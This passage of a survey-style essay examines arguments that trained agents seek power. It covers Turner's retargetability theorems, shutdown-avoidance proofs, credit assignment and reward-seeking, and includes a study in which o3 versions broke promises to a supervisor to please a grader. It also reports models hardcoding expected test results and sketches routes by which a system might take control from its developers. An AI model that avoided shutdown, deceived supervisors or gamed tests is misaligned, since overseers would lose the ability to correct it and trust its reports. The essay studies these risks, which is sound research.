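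The theorems about optimal policies apply to Q-learning with unlimited training, because in a finite environment it eventually finds an optimal policy if it keeps trying everything. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches an optimal policy already shows the tendency the theorems describe after some finite time. But that time can be very long. The learner needs about 350 billion random tries to have an even chance of finding the chocolate once.

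Training also loosens the theorems' requirement that routes match after relabelling. If two routes match for 50 steps and the agent never trains beyond step 50, any later differences between them cannot affect what it learns.

### Exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Video games show the same limit on a larger scale. Turner and Tadepalli consider a more realistic version of *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the reward at the end of a run depends on what the player has collected, with a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch and amulet. If the four amounts differ, there are 24 ways to assign them. DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015, does not learn to leave the first room, so rewards in other rooms cannot influence it, and its player stays in the first room under all 24 assignments.

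Now suppose a better learner can explore the next three rooms, which contain a sword, while the first room contains only a key. If its policy stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, because the learner knows how to get the sword and would otherwise have done so. Swapping the two values would then make the policy leave the room. Go-Explore, an algorithm published in 2021, explores far more of the level and remembers how to return to what it has found. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable, but they infer this from its skill at exploring and report no experiment that permuted its rewards.

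"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" suggests that algorithms often impress people because developers can direct them to a wider range of outcomes. If a game rewards only being in the starting position, any reasonable learner stays put. Moving that reward to the end of the game should produce a player who finishes it, but most algorithms of the time could not learn to do so. The paper similarly argues that reinforcement learning agents were safe in 2022 because they could not yet learn action sequences as complex as those needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

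Turner made a similar prediction about the open-world game Minecraft, though his theorems do not strictly cover it. Suppose an agent is rewarded for ending up in one particular region within a million blocks of the start. A weak learner will stay near the start wherever that region is. Because most regions are far away, a strong learner should learn to tame a horse and travel through the Nether, an underworld where moving one block is equivalent to moving eight above ground.

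All these learners find the useful route during training and keep it because reward reinforces it. The argument therefore supports the claim that training tends to produce power-seeking behaviour, provided that the learner has chances to gain power during training and explores well enough to find them. It does not support the claim that a trained system will find new routes by itself. Turner noted that the real world, unlike a simulator, has no resets. A system that took control from its developers would be doing so for the first time, so training could not have reinforced that exact behaviour. The system would have to generalize from something else it had learned.

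### Imitation

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what a demonstrator did. It uses no reward function, so permuting rewards changes nothing, and Turner gives it as an example of training that can't be retargeted through reward. He also expects the trained system to stay close to ordinary behaviour. He points out that it may be hard to get even a perfect imitator to do a backflip if the demonstrator can't do one.

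How much safety imitation provides depends on the demonstrations. People save money and keep fuel in their cars, and a system that copies them will pick up these habits whether or not it has any use for them. Different demonstrations produce a different policy, so developers can retarget the procedure through its data. If the demonstrators follow instructions, a user can also retarget the resulting system by changing the instruction. Theorem 3.6 does not require the parameter to be a reward. Language models first learn to predict human text, which is a kind of imitation, but developers usually train them further by reward. Reward can retarget them to the extent that this later training changes what they do.

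Turner saw a conflict between safety and usefulness. Developers want systems they can direct to many tasks, and the more outcomes they can direct a system to, the more widely the theorems apply.

### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind tried to predict how a trained agent will act in situations it has never encountered. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, meaning a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes. For simplicity, they treat the goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training.

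Many goals fit the same training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent always took the best action in the states it visited during training. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. The two goals conflict once the designers put the coin somewhere else. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent one goal from the set, with every goal equally likely.

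They then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others let it continue. They assume that no reward is negative and that the agent cannot return from there to any state it visited in training. The agent gets the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. The theorem counts the states that the agent can visit more than once on average, after discounting. If γ is 0.9, this includes any state that the agent can be sure of reaching within 22 moves and can then stay in. If γ is 0.5, the state has to be one move away.

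The proof has four steps.

1. If shutting down is optimal under some goal, shutdown must have a higher reward than each of these states. Otherwise the agent would get more by going to the state and collecting its reward repeatedly.
2. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of these states produces a goal under which the agent does better by continuing.
3. The swap changes rewards only in places the agent never visited in training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one did.
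4. Each swap moves the high reward to a different state, so two different swaps never produce the same goal.

With n such states, the choice is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown, so by Theorem 3.6 at least n times as many goals favour continuing as favour shutting down. If there are nine states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least nine tenths of the goals, ignoring ties.

This goes beyond the Q-learning example, because no reward has to reach the new states during training. If the assumptions hold, a trained agent will avoid a kind of shutdown that it has never encountered. Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying and would like future work to relax them.

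The assumption that no reward is negative matters because developers often give an agent a small negative reward for every step so that it will work quickly. If an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step and can earn no positive reward, its best choice is to shut down at once.

The assumption that the agent's goal is chosen at random is also doubtful, even in CoinRun. States with the coin in an unusual place never occur in training, so the goal set allows any rewards there, including a reward for standing still in the middle of the level. In the experiment that the paper cites, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end, so it misgeneralized by following a pattern from its training. Such a pattern might also lead an agent to avoid shutdown or to accept it, and the proportion of goals that favor each outcome does not determine which will happen.

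### Does learning a goal require planning?

A purely reactive policy can satisfy the definition of the goal set, which only compares the agent's training behaviour with what would have been best. The paper defines its learner as one that produces an optimal policy on the training data, but the second step of the proof above also assumes that the agent acts optimally in the new state, where it has no training data.

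The cart's table has no entries for such a state. A neural network would still produce some action, and even a reactive network could in principle act optimally if what it had learned generalized well enough. It would then have to do as well, in a state it had never visited, as a planner that calculates future rewards from an accurate model of that state. So the theorem assumes that the agent does as well in unfamiliar surroundings as a planner would, although it does not assume that the agent plans. The classical argument accounts for this performance in steps 4 and 5, where the system predicts consequences and chooses by them.

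We could avoid this by using "goal" in a weaker sense, for whatever reward function best describes the agent's behaviour, but then we could no longer use the theorem to predict what the agent will do. Any behaviour, including shutting down on request, is optimal for some reward function, so we would have to watch the agent in the new state before we knew which goal to attribute to it.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated the theorems with Turner, suggested how the stronger assumption might fail. If training has great difficulty producing a working planning module inside a neural network, networks might learn something closer to rules of conduct. They could then perform well on almost any reward function without acquiring convergent instrumental goals. Ngo offered this only as a hypothesis, but it means that good performance in training would not be enough to establish that a system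 has the kind of goal the proof requires.

### From most reward functions to likely behaviour

We can turn a count of reward functions into a probability only if we know how likely each one is. Thorstad objects that the 2021 theorems of Turner and colleagues are about avoiding shutdown, while the claim that agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others is only a conjecture. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to disempower humanity.

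Thorstad uses his Dreamland example to challenge the counting of reward functions directly. Suppose an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, each one step from every other, which the agent can never leave. There it can only carry out harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything either room offers, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there.

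If real agents would behave this way, developers could remove the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, the number of states does not predict behaviour, and we can't conclude much from a model representing shutdown as a single state.

The best reply is to count only differences that matter to the goals people train for, rather than counting states. Suppose a Dreamland of 97 cells adjoins the three shelves in the warehouse. If the reward is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places, Dreamland is the best destination 97 times in 100. But the warehouse's owner wants carts to reach shelves, and a cart trained to do that gains nothing from Dreamland or from shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli similarly permuted the values of four items in *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of the rewards of individual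 screens.

John Wentworth proposed a more general remedy in a review published below *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's post presenting the 2021 results. He objected that the theorems treat the world's state as a single object without parts, which makes it hard to talk about resources. In a strategy game, players constantly create and lose units and buildings, but over a long game a few resource counts largely determine what they can do. Players with very different aims therefore compete for the same few quantities. Dreamland contains many states, but it gives an agent no control over any quantity that matters elsewhere.

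These replies answer the Dreamland objection, but they make instrumental convergence depend on facts about the world and the tasks people choose. The theorems were appealing partly because they seemed to need few such facts.

Thorstad's other main objection is that permuted values are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearrangements of them. He imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options, both with very low values, raises the number of possible rankings from 2 to 24. A crime ranks first in 18 of them, yet Thorstad is hardly more likely to have become a criminal. In the same way, he argues, an agent that learns values reasonably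 well, from reasonably well-chosen training, doesn't need luck to end up accepting shutdown.

The objection is weaker when the permuted versions actually exist. If a company trains one cart for each of the three shelves, the permutations describe its real fleet, and two of the three carts will enter the hall. Thorstad's case is different because nobody raises children towards randomly permuted values, and no developer sets out to reward disempowering people. Turner himself had listed good knowledge of the objective as a way to escape his results. For example, designers might know that their reward function gives no reward once the agent has sought power. He thought relying on this was risky because much of the difficulty of alignment comes from not knowing what a specified objective will lead to.

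Another answer comes from Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which keeps the training fixed and permutes only the values that training did not determine. Good training data would therefore not rule out the permuted goals. But Thorstad's comparison still has some force. When a well-raised person meets an unfamiliar opportunity for crime, he does not value it at random, because the values he already has extend to the new case. Whether a trained network's values do the same depends on how it generalises. Thorstad is hopeful about language models, partly because GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognise the moral problem when Thorstad described it, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the means to act and nobody had raised the question.

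### Turner's reassessments

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his post on the 2021 results, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems describe the policies that are optimal for a reward function. Training on the reward changes the network's parameters, which affects how the network generalizes, but does not guarantee that it will maximize reward in new situations.

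The cart illustrates both Turner's point and its limits. Reward changed some numbers in the cart's table, and those numbers now send it to the hall, but reward is not the cart's goal. Still, if the developers had put the reward elsewhere, the numbers would send the cart elsewhere. A claim about how training responds to rewards can therefore be true even if no trained agent has reward as its goal. In his note, Turner is more positive about the 2022 paper, which moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically. However, he had already conceded when he announced that paper that it made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

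Turner conceded more in his debate with Ngo. Ngo had argued that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation. Ngo said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft but could still be sure that AlphaStar was not going to take over the world. Turner at first defended optimal policies as a simplified case to understand before moving on to realistic agents. He later added to his comment that Ngo had been "very right" and that failing to listen had made his own work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems gave interesting results, but about things such as a utility function inside an agent that plans, defined over the concepts it plans with.

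If the theorems apply only to agents that plan, they do not cover reactive policies. This seems too narrow for behaviour learned in training, because the Q-learner with three actions shows the predicted tendency and has no model of the world to plan with. Turner's reading is more convincing for situations that never occurred in training, where Krakovna and Kramar's proof requires an agent that still acts optimally for its goal. Turner and Tadepalli speculated in 2022 that a highly capable trained agent may pursue internal goals over its own model of the environment, and that different rewards would give it different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most reward functions would produce agents that seek power in the real world, but this would be because training had produced planners.

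## How reward can make resources attractive without a plan

Training can make a system collect resources without making it a planner. A system often acquires resources such as keys, fuel and money before it receives a reward, and reinforcement learning strengthens actions that tend to come before a reward. The system may then take a resource whenever it sees one, without representing what the resource is for. Whether this happens depends on how training assigns credit for a reward to earlier actions. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe credit assignment as the problem of estimating, from experience, how much an action influenced an outcome.

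### A key and a door

In a constructed example, an agent takes a key, walks to a door and opens it. Opening the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, or episode. The agent uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9, a learning rate of 1 and all action values starting at 0. At this learning rate, each update replaces an action's old value with the reward just received plus 0.9 times the highest action value in the next state.

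| | Take key | Walk to door | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one success | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After two successes | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After three successes | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

As with the cart in the warehouse, each success carries the value one step further back, and discounting shrinks it at each step. The value of taking the key reaches 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and stays there after further successes.

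Pignatelli and colleagues describe values as turning statistics about the future into properties of the present. The value of 0.81 is enough to make the agent take the key, even though the number contains no record of a door.

### One key for several tasks

So far the key has served only one goal. Suppose instead that the agent works in a building with four rooms and, in each episode, gets a reward of 1 for opening a randomly assigned room. Three of the rooms are locked and share the same key, and the fourth is unlocked. The agent must decide whether to take the key at the start, but it learns which room it needs only when it reaches the doors and can't go back.

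With the key, the agent always succeeds, and taking it is worth 0.81 as before. Without the key, it saves a step but succeeds only when it needs the unlocked room, so skipping the key is worth 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. (A small learning rate keeps the learned value of skipping near this average, while a rate of 1 would make it jump between 0 and 0.9 from one episode to the next.) If a fraction p of the tasks needs no key, skipping is worth 0.9p, so the agent learns to take the key unless 0.9p exceeds 0.81, which happens when more than 90% of its tasks need no key.

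This is instrumental convergence across tasks, stored as a learned reaction. Averaging over past episodes replaces the prediction used in the classical argument. Thorstad's objection that permuted goals do not motivate the agent also has less force here, because the developers actually give this one agent all four tasks.

The example depends on the agent choosing before it knows its task. If it could see at the start which room it needed, a table would hold separate values for each task, and the agent would learn to skip the key in the fourth task, because skipping it is worth 0.9 and taking it is worth 0.81. A general attraction to keys comes from having to act under uncertainty, or from a network that fails to tell the tasks apart.

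### Policy gradients

Many systems learn without a table of action values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and in their basic form the change to the network's parameters θ after an episode is

Δθ = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) Rₜ

Here π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) is the probability the policy assigned to the action it took at step t, given everything it had observed by then. The gradient ∇ is the direction to move the parameters θ to make that action more likely. Rₜ is the return, the sum of the rewards from step t onwards, usually discounted. Each update makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them.

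Picking up the key now gets credit after a single success, because the return at the first step includes the reward for opening the door. But the method also credits anything else the agent did on the way, such as walking in a circle, and only averaging over many episodes separates the useful steps from the useless ones.

In the building with four rooms, let p now be the probability that the policy takes the key, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a single parameter z. The average update to z is then p(1 − p) × (0.81 − 0.225). This is about 0.15 when p is 1/2 and positive for every p between 0 and 1, so on average training keeps raising the probability of taking the key. Q-learning learned the values 0.81 and 0.225. After training, the policy-gradient agent has a high probability of taking keys but doesn't store either value.

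### When the reward disappears

Suppose opening the door stops bringing reward, and the agent with the single door keeps learning at a rate of 1. After the first unrewarded episode, the value of opening the door falls to 0, but walking is still worth 0.9 and the key 0.81. Walking falls to 0 after the second episode and the key after the third, so the agent picks up the key three times without reward.

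The delay is much longer at more usual learning rates. If the rate is 0.1 and the agent keeps making the trip, then after 26 unrewarded episodes opening the door has lost nearly all of its value and is worth only 0.06. Taking the key is still worth 0.41, about half of its original value.

A policy-gradient agent may never stop taking the key. If every return is 0, the formula above gives an update of 0, so the probability of taking the key doesn't change. In practice, developers usually subtract a prediction of the return from Rₜ, so an episode with a lower return than predicted makes the actions in it less likely. This lasts only until the prediction has also fallen to 0. After that, the agent becomes less likely to take the key only if taking it is penalized or gets in the way of another reward. If the developers have stopped training, low returns have no effect on either kind of agent.

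A planner that learned a door was now worthless would leave its key at once. The classical argument explains resource-gathering by its usefulness, so it gives no reason to expect the behaviour to continue once it stops being useful. A reactive system can keep gathering for longer than a planner would. Some reinforcement learning agents collect keys they have no use for, and animals will work for tokens that have no value in themselves.

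### What training has to supply

The agent first has to come across the means in training, unlike the cart, which never encountered the lever. Pignatelli and colleagues use a key and a door to distinguish exploration from credit assignment. Exploration has to produce a first success, which happens by chance, and credit assignment then has to determine which actions contributed to it.

The reward must also follow soon enough. With a discount factor γ, the influence of later rewards fades over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If the reward came 22 steps after the key, the key would be worth less than 0.1 at γ = 0.9, and the agent would choose an immediate reward of 0.1 over the key.

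Raising γ doesn't remove the problem, because unrelated rewards between picking up the key and using it can obscure the key's effect. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes a test called Key-to-Door. The agent can pick up a key in one room, then collects apples for reward in a second, and can open a door in a third for a further reward if it has the key. Standard agents failed to pick up the key reliably. An ordinary network with a short-term memory and no discounting learned to pick it up when the reward from apples varied little, but did worse as that variation grew.

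*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a version of the test in which the agent never learns to pick up the key. The apples bring a total of 10 or 100 points, depending on luck, while the key and door add only 1. A lucky episode scores 46 points above average with the key and 45 above without it, while an unlucky one scores 44 below average with the key and 45 below without it.

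Better algorithms have extended this limit. Hung and colleagues' method lets an agent at the door retrieve its memory of the first room and pass value directly back to that room, skipping the apples, and with this method the agent learned to fetch the key. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), a standard agent learned to pick the apples but not to fetch the key consistently, while an agent with an added mechanism for linking distant events learned both. The task is harder with several keys in a row. In *Contrastive Retrospection* (2022), an exploration method strong enough for *Montezuma's Revenge* solved the task with one key but failed as the number of keys grew. *Look Back* (2026) still uses the test, with a learned model of the environment helping to assign credit during training.

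A system can also learn to pick up the key without passing values back. *Decision Transformer* (2021) used recordings of agents that had moved at random through a version of Key-to-Door. A method based on action values performed poorly, but a network that simply imitated the successful episodes learned near-optimal routes. Every successful episode included picking up the key, so the network learned to do that too. This qualifies the previous section's point about imitation, because demonstrators with no habit of gathering resources can still produce an imitator that has one if the developers keep only the successful demonstrations.

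The more extra steps a means requires, the more often tasks must need it for it to be worthwhile. In the four-room building, the key takes one extra step, so it is worth taking if more than a tenth of the tasks need it. If it took seven extra steps, more than half of the tasks would have to need it. A means that helps in one task out of a thousand would have to require almost no extra effort, and even then it would receive few updates.

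The last condition is that the agent can recognize the means and can later tell whether it has acquired them. Some versions of the test provide this information directly. In *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021), the agent's input includes a signal that is 1 if it holds the key and 0 otherwise. Without such a signal, the Q-learner with the single door would learn to leave the key behind, although the door never opens without it. Suppose it arrives with the key in half of its episodes. It then values opening the door at 0.5, whether or not it has the key. Setting off without the key gets it to the door one step sooner, so it values that at 0.45 and taking the key at only about 0.41. A policy-gradient agent avoids this mistake because it credits each action with the reward that actually followed.

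Under this condition, training should most easily produce an attraction to a resource when the input shows how much of it the system has, as a bank balance or fuel gauge does. An attraction to something like a good reputation, which has real effects but does not appear in the input, should develop more slowly.

### Does the agent come to pursue reward?

The agent in these examples ends up attracted to keys. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes an agent's dispositions by strengthening the computations that led to it, and that the agent need not represent reward at all. Many people had expected a capable agent trained by reward to pursue the reward itself. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, similarly holds that model-free methods use reward only as a source of updates, so the trained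 agent repeats and generalizes what brought reward before.

In one of Turner's examples, people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen its routines for spotting and grabbing trash. The robot might later discover what the button does, but no update has strengthened a tendency to press it. If the robot pursued reward, it would have a reason to take control of the button, which would give it power over the people who train it. A robot acting on its trained dispositions is instead drawn to whatever regularly preceded the reward, which might include a resource such as a charged battery.

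Turner later restricted the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. A Q-learner that tried every action often enough would eventually press the button, and the value of pressing it would spread back to earlier steps like the value of the door. Turner replied that no real agent explores so thoroughly, because trying everything once would destroy it. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the essayist Gwern's contrary view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two positions are less opposed if training sometimes produces a mesa-optimizer, which could have reward as its internal objective even though the outer algorithm only adjusted its parameters.

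In 2025 Turner conceded that he had overlooked that language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so updates can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He now thought it more likely that a model would come to pursue reward, though he still predicted that ordinary training alone would not cause this. Many models cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test results into their code, but he did not count this as pursuing reward, since a model can exploit a badly specified task without aiming for the reward signal.

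*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more direct evidence. The researchers took successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) that rewards completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. In the test, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

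Højmark and colleagues give much the same explanation for the trend as the one above for the key's value. Working out what the grader wants scores well in many environments, so they expect further training to make models rely on this strategy more. It applies more widely than the key, which opened three rooms out of four, because the grader's preferences matter in every graded task. A system must again recognize the means, and they expect models that understand their own situation better to find the strategy with less training.

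The results do not settle the dispute with Turner, because the study defines reward-seeking as letting beliefs about the grader guide behaviour. That definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses it for something else. The results also do not show what a purely reactive policy would do, because o3 reasons in writing before it acts and often mentions the grader in that reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, also allows that a model may cheat from a narrow learned habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how anyone will score its work.

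## The argument that learned reactions do not reach far enough

Reward can train a system to seek keys, or a grader's approval, if these occur in its training. Taking control from the people who run the system would be harder, because it would probably take many steps in situations unlike training, and the early steps would bring no reward. A planner with a good enough model of the world can work out the steps in advance. A system that only reacts must already have a suitable reaction for each step, and its training did not reward learning these reactions.

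Suppose the route to control has 20 steps, any mistake ends the attempt, and the system's habits produce the right action at each step with probability 1/2. About one attempt in a million succeeds. Even with a probability of 0.9 per step, about seven attempts in eight fail. In an ordinary task, training would correct the weak steps, because each success would strengthen the actions that led to it. Here, the system has no success to learn from until it has already taken control.

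This objection concerns reactive systems however well they are trained, whereas Turner and Tadepalli's point that the agents of 2022 could not yet learn to resist shutdown was about the training methods of the time.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge made the general case in Conjecture's post on direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer works on each problem as it arises, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves for a single decision. An amortized optimizer has learned from many problems and their solutions, and it maps each new problem straight to an answer. The learning takes a lot of computation but each later use takes little, so the average computation per use falls with repeated use. Image classifiers and model-free reinforcement learning are examples of amortized optimization.

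A chess program that searches needs only the rules, and with enough computation it can play arbitrarily well, in ways that look nothing like its earlier play. An amortized player needs millions of games, and extra computation only brings it closer to what those games imply. Millidge uses this difference to criticize the idea of asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. A model trained on the internet of 2022 learns what people wrote by 2022, so a more accurate model would only imitate their guesses about such a textbook more closely.

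He therefore expects amortized systems to stay close to their previous behaviour. They can depart from it only as far as the learned function generalizes, and he thinks neural networks almost certainly cannot generalize arbitrarily far. He concludes that such systems are less likely to gain abilities suddenly and are probably much safer overall, with misgeneralization as the main remaining risk.

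"Arbitrarily far" is a high standard, though, and a system that generalizes only moderately far could still do a lot of damage. Planners that have to learn their model of the world, as MuZero does, also depend on generalization, because they will compute a bad plan if the model is wrong about an unfamiliar situation. Millidge also notes that planning has struggled in settings with many possible actions, a lot of chance and hidden information, conditions found in most of the real world. However, a planner can combine parts of its model in new ways. If its model includes the facts that levers close gates and that gates stop guards, it can use a lever to stop a guard even if no lever was used that way in training.

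Millidge expected advanced systems to be mostly amortized, with some direct optimization. People seem to work this way, acting automatically on familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and difficult. AlphaGo also combines the two, using learned judgements about promising moves to guide its search. The objection does not apply to a mixed system that can plan whenever its reactions fail.

### Are controllers less worrying?

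In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski distinguishes mesa-optimizers, which search internally, from mesa-controllers, which steer toward a result by any effective means. He gives the main reason to worry less about controllers that don't search, which is that it is unclear why a neural network would memorize highly effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective doesn't need to have memorized them, because it can compute a strategy when it needs one.

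Demski replied that if a controller and a searcher are equally effective, they are equally dangerous. This is true, but the objection is that they would not be equally effective outside training. His other reply, that there is no clear line between searching and remembering, answers the objection better. He described a continuum from brute-force search, through heuristic search and iterative methods such as binary search, to calculus, decision trees and finally lookup tables. Calculus can find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation, without comparing candidate points, yet it works on curves that nobody has seen before.

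Real networks have to compress what they learn, so they are not lookup tables. Demski argued that compressed strategies would probably include the instrumental behaviours that worry people, since these are common to many effective strategies. Suppose a small network has to steer a cart through a thousand different warehouses. It may not have the capacity to store a separate route through each, but it could learn to enter whichever room has more doors. In a new warehouse, it would then choose the room that gives it more power, without predicting anything.

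A single rule like this can't carry out a route of 20 steps, however, and Demski gave a reason to doubt that many rules would work together. If a system does not represent an objective explicitly, the fact that it has learned one misaligned behaviour gives little reason to expect that it will learn another that serves the same end. He didn't think this ruled controllers out of the problem, but it matters a great deal for power-seeking. A preference for rooms with many doors, a habit of collecting keys and an aversion to guards would each tend to increase a cart's power, but they would amount to a takeover only if they happened to fit together. Such habits may fit together more often than most, since a key is useful to a cart that likes doors, but that is far from a coordinated strategy.

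### Two tests

Observers can't usually tell from a successful run whether a system planned it. They can learn more by changing the situation after training.

A devaluation test checks whether a system stops pursuing a means once its result is no longer valuable. Psychologists developed the test for animals, but it is easy to run on the cart that learned to turn right because the reward was on shelf C. The experimenters start the cart in the hall and let it go to C without reward until the entry for "go to C" has fallen to 0. Then they switch off learning, so that failures during the test can't correct the other entries, and put the cart back at the junction. A planner whose model included the empty shelf would have no reason to enter the hall. The cart still turns right, because the entry for that turn is still 0.9.

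For a transfer test, they could add the lever that locks out the guard, since training never rewarded the cart for pulling it.

| | Devaluation test | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The result loses its worth, but the means is still available | A new means to power appears, but the goal stays the same |
| Planner with an accurate model | Stops using the means at once | Uses the means the first time it would help |
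| Table of action values | Keeps using the means until further training lowers its value | Has no entry for the means, so makes no purposeful use of it |
| Reactive neural network | Keeps using the means, unless training taught it to respond to some visible sign of the change | Uses the means if it resembles something that training rewarded |

Neither test identifies planning with certainty. If a lamp above each shelf had shown during training whether the shelf carried a reward, a reactive network could have learned to ignore the hall when the lamps were off. It would pass the devaluation test without predicting anything. A planner can fail the same test if it values the means for their own sake. It can also fail the transfer test if its model leaves out the means, as AlphaGo's model leaves out its off switch. Experimenters therefore need to know what the training contained, which is hard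 to establish for a system trained on much of the internet.

The tests are more informative together. If a network pulls an unfamiliar lever the first time it would help, but also keeps pulling levers when there is nothing left to gain, that would suggest a learned reaction that extends to new means, which the objection treats as unlikely.

### Familiar steps in a new order

A route to power can be new as a whole even if a system has practised every step of it. Breaking into a computer, for example, may consist of reading documentation, writing a script, running it and correcting the errors, and a system may have done each of these thousands of times for harmless reasons. If broad training raises the probability of the right action at each of the 20 steps from 0.5 to 0.99, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds rises from about one in a million to about four in five. The calculation behind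 the objection therefore depends heavily on how much the training covers.

Language models' training data includes many descriptions of people gaining power, in histories of coups, reports of fraud and advice on office politics. By Millidge's own account, an amortized system approximates the behaviour in its data, so staying close to this data would not rule out power-seeking.

Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that systems, like people, misgeneralize less often and in fewer ways as they become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. A simple agent trained to open chests with keys may end up collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

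Whether broad training helps in this way depends on what varies between the training environments. If the developers include many environments where collecting keys doesn't help, the agent can learn the difference between keys and chests. But if staying switched on was useful in every training environment, adding more of the same kind won't teach a system to accept shutdown, and may only teach it to stay on in more circumstances.

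Developers can also train a reactive policy to copy a planner's choices. A search program could find good routes through a million simulated warehouses, some with guards and levers, and a network could learn to predict the program's first move in each. The network would then pull levers in warehouses it had never encountered, without comparing any routes. Chess networks trained on a search program's evaluations work similarly.

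This partly answers the objection, since it shows that a system can act on the results of planning without being able to plan. But the network still learns only from the problems that the planner solved. If none of the simulated warehouses had a lever, the planner never demonstrated pulling one, though it would have worked out what to do with one. The network would have to generalize to the lever from similar cases. If the simulations did include levers, a network that uses one in a new warehouse is applying what it learned in training to a new place rather than discovering a new means.

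### Heuristics that call on planners

Matthew Barnett argued in *Malign generalization without internal search* that a system can be competent and dangerous without searching for strategies. His example is a simulated lunar lander. A pair of flags marks the landing pad, but during training the pad is also always red. The lander might learn to fire its thrusters according to whether the red ground is to the left, to the right or directly below. If the real pad were then blue and a nearby crater red, the lander would steer skilfully into the crater. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later studied such failures without Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that the system has a particular internal structure.

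The lander applies its skill in the wrong place but doesn't acquire a new one. It still uses two thrusters in the ways that training rewarded, and none of its three rules would help it prevent someone from switching it off.

To show that such agents could be highly capable, Barnett imagined a more complex one. Its outer loop still recognizes a situation and triggers the matching response, but the responses can be elaborate subroutines, such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris, and some can run powerful searches. An agent that uses these searches is no longer strictly reactive, because a route-finder compares possible courses of action. But the agent might still acquire its aims by reaction. For example, it could have a learned habit of seeking access to any locked file it comes across, and use a planning subroutine to get that access. It could then do much more than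 its habits alone would allow, even though no part of it had worked out why access is useful.

In the comments, Evan Hubinger replied that this is optimization with an objective that changes according to the situation, so it fits his account of mesa-optimizers. He also thought, with considerable uncertainty, that a system would need optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered by describing a person who is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It would be more natural to say that this person is following a rule with two cases, though we could also say that he is maximizing one strange objective. The disagreement is mostly about which description is more useful. On the question of reach, Barnett's example does little to refute Hubinger, because Barnett's most capable agent gets much of its ability from search.

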